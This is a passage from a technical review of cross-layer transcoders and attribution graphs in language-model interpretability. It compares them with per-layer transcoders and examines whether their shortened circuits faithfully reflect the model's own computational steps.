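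If we ignore the normalisation constants, Pˡ has no effect on the direct path within one token position. Suppose latent i reads layer 3 and has activation 4, and the dot products of its decoder vectors with eⱼ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5. If j reads layer 6, the edge is 4 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 4. If j reads layer 5, only the writes at layers 3 and 4 come before it, so the edge is 4 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 3.2. The formula sums the dot products because a CLT's decoder vectors are separate additions to the stream. A weakly causal crosscoder needs only one dot product, because its decoder vector at layer t represents the whole feature as it appears in the stream at that layer.

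A path through attention works the same way. If a head attends to i's token with weight 0.5, and one of i's decoder vectors, once multiplied by the head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.6 with eⱼ, that path adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Dunefsky and colleagues used essentially the same method for per-layer transcoders, and the CLT version extends it to latents with several decoder vectors. Every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and from a token to the same token or a later one. A latent therefore can't be part of its own explanation, and two latents can't be part of each other's, as they could in the acausal crosscoder.

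The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input before the JumpReLU, but removing one can change the latent's activation by more than the edge's value. Suppose a latent has an input of 4 and a threshold of 2, and one edge supplies 3 of the input. Removing that edge leaves an input of 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 4, to 0, instead of by 3.

### Attribution graphs

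Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors, and the scores of likely next tokens. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from an output ends if it reaches one.

In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these feed latents for the complete acronym. Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20 percent.

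The weight of a direct path is the same on every prompt, so in principle one graph could cover all inputs. But with millions of latents, many weights connect latents that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights. A graph for a single prompt contains only active latents, which avoids this problem but also leaves out latents that others have suppressed.

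### A node for the missing step

The toy model from the earlier sections shows what the new target changes. Its MLP reads (A, 0) and writes (0, B), where B = ReLU(A − 1). The next layer copies the stream, so the MLP there writes nothing. A CLT has to predict only these two outputs, and one latent is enough. It reads A with weight 1 and a bias of −1, and writes (0, 1) to the first MLP's output:

| Value of A | Input from A | Input after the bias | Activation | Predicted MLP output |
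|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

(This latent uses a ReLU with a bias to match the MLP's formula. The CLT equations above have no bias, but a JumpReLU latent that reads A with weight ½ and has a threshold of 0.75 gives the same activations for these three values.)

The MLP's computation is now its own node. One edge enters it from the source of A, a token embedding or an earlier latent, and other edges lead from it to whatever reads B. A CLT also rules out the two faulty arrangements that a weakly causal crosscoder allowed. The latent can't read B from the stream, because the MLP hasn't written it yet, and a latent for "A without B" has no use, because the CLT doesn't have to reconstruct A.

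As with the weakly causal crosscoder, the training data has to include cases where A is 1, or a latent without the bias could fit just as well. The toy model also has only one step. If a second MLP computed another feature from B, a single latent could read A and write both B and the new feature. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that the sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts.

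### Path length, replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from CLTs and per-layer transcoders on three measures. To compute the measures, they took the absolute value of every edge and scaled each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges.

- **Average path length** is the number of edges on the paths from token embeddings to the output, averaged by path strength.
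- **Replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that starts at token embeddings rather than at error nodes. Such influence passes only through latents on its way.
- **Completeness score** is the share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over nodes by their influence on the output.

For example, suppose an output gets 30 percent of its input directly from a token, 10 percent from an error node and 60 percent from a chain of latents. Each latent in the chain gets 25 percent of its input from error nodes and the rest from the node before it, and the chain starts at a token:

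| Latents in the chain | Average path length | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Three | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

The longer chain has a much lower replacement score because errors enter at every step, but its completeness score hardly changes because each node is about as well explained as before.

The results for the 18-layer model follow the same pattern. Both methods had 10 million latents in total:

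| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated graphs on 260 prompts, but their tables list each of these figures beside a link to one example graph. It is unclear from the text whether the figures are averages or describe only the example graphs.

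A rough calculation suggests that path length accounts for most of the gap in replacement scores. If every step on a path lost the same share to errors, the replacement score would be the completeness score raised to the power of the path length. That gives 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, for the CLT and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported values. Raising the per-layer transcoders' completeness to 0.80 without shortening their paths would increase their score only to 0.44. Shorter paths would raise the score even if the CLT got them by skipping steps that the original model takes.

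Ameisen and colleagues attribute much of the shortening to amplification, where similar latents at successive layers activate one another. On one prompt, a path of seven edges through latents for Copenhagen collapsed into latents at layer 1. Shorter paths make the graph smaller and reduce the risk that a single missing latent stops an analyst from tracing a path further back.

### Comparisons at equal cost

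Comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders at equal numbers of latents favours the CLT, because its latents have more weights on average. By the same count as for weakly causal crosscoders, a CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, has about five times as many weights as the transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others when given the same amount of training compute. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours.

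Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with CLTs on GPT-2 Small in 2025. They gave the two methods roughly equal numbers of weights by using 131,072 latents per layer for the transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for a given number of active latents, but they described per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse". Part of the large gap on the 18-layer model may therefore come from the CLT's greater size, though the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

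### Skip connections

If an MLP merely strengthens a feature that is already in the stream, its output there is a linear function of its input. A matrix can reproduce this without any active latent. A skip connection adds such a matrix W to the prediction:

ŷˡ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢˡ + Wˡxˡ + constant

Each layer has its own W, which maps that MLP's input to the same MLP's output.

McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs with and without skip connections for Gemma Scope 2. These CLTs cover every layer of the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and have about 256,000 or 512,000 latents. At a given L0, both CLTs and single-layer transcoders explained more of the variance in MLP outputs when they had skip connections.

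CLTs also made graphs smaller. For the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", McDougall and colleagues ranked the latents in each graph by influence and counted how many were needed to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders, and skip connections lowered the number for both. The researchers say that CLTs generally gave sparser graphs in their tests, but they published curves only for this prompt, including those comparing skip connections.

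Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got less favourable results when they added skip connections to per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. They had hoped that skip connections would provide much of a CLT's benefit with fewer resources, because the skip matrices at later layers transform whatever an earlier latent wrote, which gives that latent something like extra decoder vectors. Reconstruction error fell, but replacement scores did not improve, and except at very high sparsity, transcoders with skip connections usually did worse than those without. On a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT.

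The group suspects that skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. This could explain why the two results differ, because the studies measured different things. A skip connection can make a graph smaller by removing the need for some latents, without reducing the error nodes' share of influence on the output.

### Choosing latents across all layers

A CLT also has to divide its active latents among the layers. The simplest use of TopK gives every layer the same number, but some MLPs are much harder to predict than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) examined a CLT for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with ten active latents per layer. The CLT left 5 to 12 percent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19.

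The paper's method ranks the latents of all layers together for each token and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. This fixes the total but lets the number at each layer vary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already tried a similar global ranking, with early results about as good as ordinary TopK, but *Cross-Layer TopK* compares it with other methods in more detail. All four dictionaries in the comparison are CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer:

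| How the CLT selects latents | Active latents per token, all layers | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK over all layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK over all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

BatchTopK did slightly better than the new method during training, with 27.0 percent of the variance unexplained. It did worse on new text because its fixed thresholds were too high and left only 289 latents active.

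The new method gave 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, to the last layer. Part of this pattern comes from the CLT's causal structure. A latent at an early layer can write to every later MLP output, so it can reduce the error at many layers, while a latent at the last layer can reduce it at only one. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although its output is easy to predict, and latents from earlier layers provided much of the reconstruction for the last layers. Even so, compared with giving every layer the same number of latents, the new method increased the error in the last nine layers by up to 2.2 percentage points and reduced it in the other 27.

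The clearest comparison is between the two forms of TopK, which had the same number of active latents and the same training settings. Choosing latents across layers lowered the unexplained variance by only 0.6 points but raised the replacement score by 0.04. The comparison with JumpReLU is harder to interpret because that CLT used the penalty from Gemma Scope 2 instead of Ameisen and colleagues' tanh penalty, missed its target of 360 active latents, and had 41 percent of its latents inactive throughout the final check, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK versions. Better settings might close some of the gap. Despite having the worst reconstruction, the JumpReLU CLT had the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its larger number of active latents.

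The scores are averages over 100 prompts, which the researchers selected much as Ameisen and colleagues did. The model had to predict the correct token with less than about 82 percent confidence, and the token had to be rare and not appear earlier in the prompt. The last condition excludes cases like "Aunt Sally", where the model can copy the answer from earlier in the prompt and a graph with fixed attention patterns explains least. The comparison contains no per-layer transcoders, so it does not retest whether writing to several layers is worthwhile.

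For 36 layers, a CLT needs 666 sets of decoder vectors, one for each pair of reading and writing layers, while per-layer transcoders need 36. Sparse kernels are simpler to use when the number of active latents is fixed, and on 128 GPUs these kernels helped cut the time for one training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Larger CLTs still required too much computation for the researchers to train, although doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 percent of its value in the range they tested.

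## Whether the shorter circuit is the model's own

A latent that writes to several layers shortens a circuit by replacing many copies of a feature with one node. But those layers may contain successive steps of a computation instead of copies, and the training loss does not distinguish the two cases. When they contain steps, the graph leaves out part of what the model does. This objection applies to acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal crosscoders, because even a latent that cannot read later layers can merge a cause with its effect.

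### A step that disappears

We can extend the toy model with a third feature, C. The first MLP still computes B = ReLU(A − 1), but the next MLP, which used to write nothing, now reads B and writes C = ReLU(B) along a new direction. B and C are both 1 when A is 2, and both 0 when A is 0 or 1.

A CLT can represent this with two latents, one that reads A and writes B and one that reads B and writes C, or with a single latent that reads A, writes B to the first MLP's output, and writes C to the second's. Both reconstruct the two outputs exactly. The two latents each have a decoder norm of 1, for a total of 2, while the single latent has a norm of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. Under the tanh penalty from the previous section, with c = 1, the two latents add 1.52λ to the loss and the single latent adds 0.89λ. Under a TopK rule, the single latent takes up one place instead of two. Training therefore favours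 the single latent, which leaves out the step from B to C.

The two versions make different predictions when we edit the stream between the MLPs:

| Edit | C in the model | C with two latents | C with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, A is 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduce A from 2 to 1 before the first MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B after the first MLP, A is 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add B after the first MLP, A is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

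The single latent wrongly predicts that removing B leaves C unchanged. Testing different values of A would not reveal the mistake, because ReLU(ReLU(A − 1)) always equals ReLU(A − 1). The usual graph measures don't detect it either. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, so both get perfect replacement and completeness scores, and the single latent's graph has shorter paths even though it is wrong.

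### A CLT that learned a lookup table

The forum post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested the objection by training a CLT on a small network whose weights the researchers had set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is active only when a is 1 and b is −1. The second MLP has one neuron, which adds up the outputs of those four and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both pairs differ.

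The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, using eight latents at the first layer and none at the second. Four of the eight each activated on one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the results of both steps directly. The other four detected pairs whose inputs were equal. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps, because a latent at the second layer read the first MLP's results.

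A lookup table like this is practical only when there are few cases. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations would make the expression true, and the table would need one latent for each. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger settings, so a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps.

One reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, and said that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. One of the researchers replied that two different algorithms can agree on every input, as different methods of multiplication do. The chain from A to B to C is an example, as long as only A can produce B. If a new input produced B without A, the single latent would miss C. In practice, then, a CLT that uses a different algorithm from the model's may often also make wrong predictions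 on unfamiliar data.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues had already published a possible example from a real model. Their 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The per-layer transcoder graph contains the seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents described earlier, which the CLT collapses into latents at layer 1. If the later latents only amplify the feature, collapsing them loses little.

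In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other through successive layers. The CLT graph cannot show this loop because its Copenhagen latents have fixed activations from layer 1 onwards. If the model works this way, removing the Denmark latents partway through should weaken the Copenhagen latents at later layers, whereas the CLT predicts no change.

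Ameisen and colleagues call this unfaithful to the extent that the underlying model also contains the loop, but they do not report testing whether it does.

### Matching activations and matching mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2024 note, under the heading "Literal vs Isomorphic Models". They described the progression from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoders as a gradual move away from the literal model. They defended this by arguing that a simplified model with error terms can predict the same activations as the original at every layer, which makes it a kind of exact isomorphism. They accepted that this has downsides, but thought it quite plausible that the gain in interpretability would outweigh them.

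The match is weak evidence because, as with the local replacement model, the error terms guarantee it, even for an untrained dictionary. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a language model by editing the weights, then built attribution graphs for the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. Error terms can make such a graph match the edited model's activations, even though the CLT has no information about the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. These scores can therefore show that a CLT no longer fits a model, but they do this by measuring reconstruction error, which was zero in the chain from A to C.

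A dictionary can also predict activations well without any error terms and still use a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a transcoder for a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The exact solution has two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The transcoder found this solution by default. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on this input and produced the whole answer, while the latents for the three positions rotated so that they no longer responded to it. The layer itself does not treat that input differently from any other. Memorising it let the transcoder use fewer active latents, and Olah found that the effect depended on the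 amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Olah also gives a reason to expect limits on this divergence. Each transcoder has to predict the model's real state after a single nonlinear step. By analogy, two sorting algorithms that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for a CLT, because its predictions have to match the model at every layer but it doesn't have to compute each layer's state from the previous one. For example, the single latent in the toy model predicts both B and C correctly but computes C directly from A.

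*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, the animal that biologists study in place of another. It argues more generally that matching outputs can support a conclusion only if behaviour can distinguish it from the alternatives. It also claims that researchers consider a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, but Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how the two models respond to perturbations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets a similar standard and adds that the choice of interventions is part of any claim of faithfulness, since an explanation may hold when researchers change a tenth of its internal variables at a time but fail when they change half.

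### Steering a latent that writes to many layers

Perturbation tests of a CLT have the double-counting problem described earlier for acausal crosscoders, because a latent's output at one layer may help cause its output at the next.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP in that range would output with the latent changed, then hold the outputs at those values. They also hold attention patterns at their original values. MLPs after the range respond normally.

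Holding the outputs fixed prevents double-counting, but it also overwrites knock-on effects within the range. In the acronym example from the previous section, the latents for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mainly through other latents at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further, because a range that covers the later latents prevents them from responding.

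An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the latents within the range after each change. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the CLT predicts them, and errors can build up over repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for testing a graph.

Constrained patching also confirms some edges almost automatically. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. With attention fixed, the edge from A to B is a dot product between what A writes and what B reads, so, as Ameisen and colleagues note, suppressing A necessarily suppresses B. The responses of C and the word are a better test of the graph's predictions.

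In the toy model, even that test can miss the skipped step. If we remove the single latent from both MLPs, C disappears because we have subtracted it. If we remove the latent from the first MLP only, B disappears, and so does C, because the model's second MLP needs B to produce it. An analyst who predicted only that C depends on this latent would be right both times. To detect the skipped step, the analyst would have to use the latent's separate decoder vectors, which imply that C survives when only the write at the first MLP is removed.

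Most experiments in *Circuit Tracing* are coarser than this. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several related latents together, checked the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal value, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. For instance, setting a single "say _A" latent to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect on the acronym, and they needed −5 times for a clear effect. They think interventions capture a mechanism only incompletely, even when the latents play the expected roles.

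Their results on arithmetic show that such tests can confirm part of a graph without explaining every output. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98. The size path still supplied the 9 while the last digit changed, which supports the separation of the two paths. The 8 looked like the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

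Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyming word before it writes a line of poetry, with latents for the planned word active at the preceding line break. *Planning or Improvisation?*, a replication study from September 2026, reproduced the shape of the intervention results on open models with open CLTs, but none of its probes found the planned-word latents at the line break. Latents chosen by the similarity of their decoder vectors also led to a different conclusion from latents chosen by attribution, although the interventions worked in the same way. The smaller models may lack the original mechanism, so this does not refute the result for Haiku, but it does mean that a similar response to an intervention is not enough to establish a similar circuit.

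### How well graphs predict perturbations

In broader tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in turn, not just a few interesting ones, and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. A latent's total influence on the output, over all paths in the graph, predicted the shift better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the latent's activation alone.

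They then compared pairs of latents, removing the earlier latent over a range from its reading layer to two layers later. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the relative change in the later latent's activation was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so larger influences usually went with larger effects, but this does not show that the graph predicted the size of those effects. Both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation also does not test whether the graph correctly distinguished excitation from suppression. Some of the agreement comes from the direct edges that constrained patching almost guarantees, though the paper gives no figure for how much.

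The most demanding test compared how whole patterns of activity changed in the local replacement model and the original model. With attention fixed in both, the researchers perturbed the two models in the same way by changing earlier latents, adding encoder vectors to the residual stream, or adding random vectors. They then measured how each later layer changed.

One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since a similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the two changes have the same length and the error is relative to their squared length. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation.

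The differences compounded over more layers, as the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause much of the error in size, since the original model recalculates them after a perturbation. They conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream. This test therefore offers the least support for a CLT's long-range connections.

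However, per-layer transcoders did not do clearly better. Their cosine similarities were similar. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. If skipped steps were the main source of error, we would expect per-layer transcoders to do clearly better, although averaging over many perturbations could hide mistakes about particular steps.

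### Signs of skipped steps in language models

*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* argues that extra decoder vectors add little to an active latent's sparsity penalty, because the norm of N equal vectors concatenated together grows only with √N. A CLT should therefore do as much of the computation as possible with early latents. The paper looked for evidence of this in two language models.

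In GPT-2 Small, the CLT did have far more active latents at the first layer than at later ones, often over three times as many. Jointly trained per-layer transcoders with similar settings had about the same number at every layer. The pattern differs in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that the JumpReLU CLT for this model averaged between 1.35 and 28.49 active latents per layer, peaking at layer 16 of 36. The paper's own method peaked at the same layer, and from layers 5 to 27 its allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to predict (a correlation of 0.85). The exception was the surplus at the first few layers described earlier. Such a surplus doesn't prove that steps are missing, because an early latent may write to later layers only to amplify a persistent feature.

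The post also traced 60 prompts through Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution to the predicted word came from latents at the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth. Different groups had trained the two sets of dictionaries, so other differences in training may explain part of this contrast.

The post's main case study is a line from the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains late latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. These latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and inactive on all 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit on an invented licence also favoured "-ing" forms.

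The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which connected the prediction mostly to latents for individual tokens in the first two layers. They concluded from the per-layer graph that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, whereas the CLT graph suggested memorisation alone.

The edits are good evidence that the model represents this grammatical feature and that the feature can affect the licence text. They are weaker evidence that the sparsity penalty caused the CLT to omit it. As another reader noted, the CLT may have happened to miss this feature, since any dictionary of limited size misses many. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases. They also admit that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct and the intermediate structure in the per-layer transcoders could be an artifact. *Cross-Layer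 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the version listed by ICML, still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

### Whether per-layer transcoders show the real steps

The latents of per-layer transcoders, which much of this evidence treats as the standard, may not match the model's own steps either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these latents accounted for about half or more of all latent activations.

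The remaining latents were less reliable. In one dictionary of about 65,000 latents, 13,000 had a close match in a second training run, and 9,600 of those were neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoders' Jacobians, which describe how small changes in input change the output, with those of the real MLP. The transcoders matched the MLP mainly through their neuron-like latents.

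They then kept only the most active neurons and corrected the result with a learned linear map. This reconstructed the MLP's outputs worse than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. If a CLT and per-layer transcoders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out which requires intervening on the model.

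*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* proposes blocking what one layer passes to the next, rather than removing a neuron, and checking whether the later feature survives. If two MLPs build the feature jointly as almost parallel branches, each should still write its part, but if the later MLP transforms an intermediate result, its output should change. In the toy model, hiding B from the second MLP makes C disappear.

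### Changing the training objective

The post's preferred remedy is to sum the decoder norms of the separate layers, as the original crosscoder loss did, instead of taking the norm of the joined vector. In the toy model, the single latent would then have a total norm of 2, the same as two separate latents, so it would lose its advantage under a linear penalty. But the tanh penalty levels off, so if the sum goes inside the tanh, the single latent still adds a smaller penalty, 0.96λ compared with 1.52λ for the two separate latents. Applying tanh to each layer's norm separately would make the penalties equal. Under a TopK rule, neither change would remove the advantage, because the single latent still takes one place and the separate latents take two.

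One reader tried summed norms while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. Summing the norms also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the tanh penalty harder to tune. The trial was informal and did not measure faithfulness directly.

Another proposal lets each latent write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. The window would prevent long jumps but not short ones, and the chain from A to C fits inside it. The post also suggests penalising uneven numbers of active latents across layers, though this could force latents into layers that do little. Another suggestion is to reward latents whose activations follow those of real neurons.

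Olah tested a more direct approach on the absolute-value problem. He added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Comparing full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, so he estimated the difference with random vectors. The penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three affected inputs remained slightly rotated.

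Applying the same idea to each MLP separately would reveal the missing step in the toy model. When A is 2, a small change in B changes C by the same amount, so the entry for B's effect on C in the second MLP's Jacobian is 1. The single latent doesn't read B, so the CLT's corresponding entry is 0.

Olah tested Jacobian matching only on single-layer transcoders in a toy problem, and he does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model. When a feature shares its neurons with many others, the MLP's Jacobian also contains small effects from those other features, which a good dictionary should leave out. A transcoder could also match the right Jacobian using latents that have large weights but are barely active, though he found that a tanh penalty reduces this problem.
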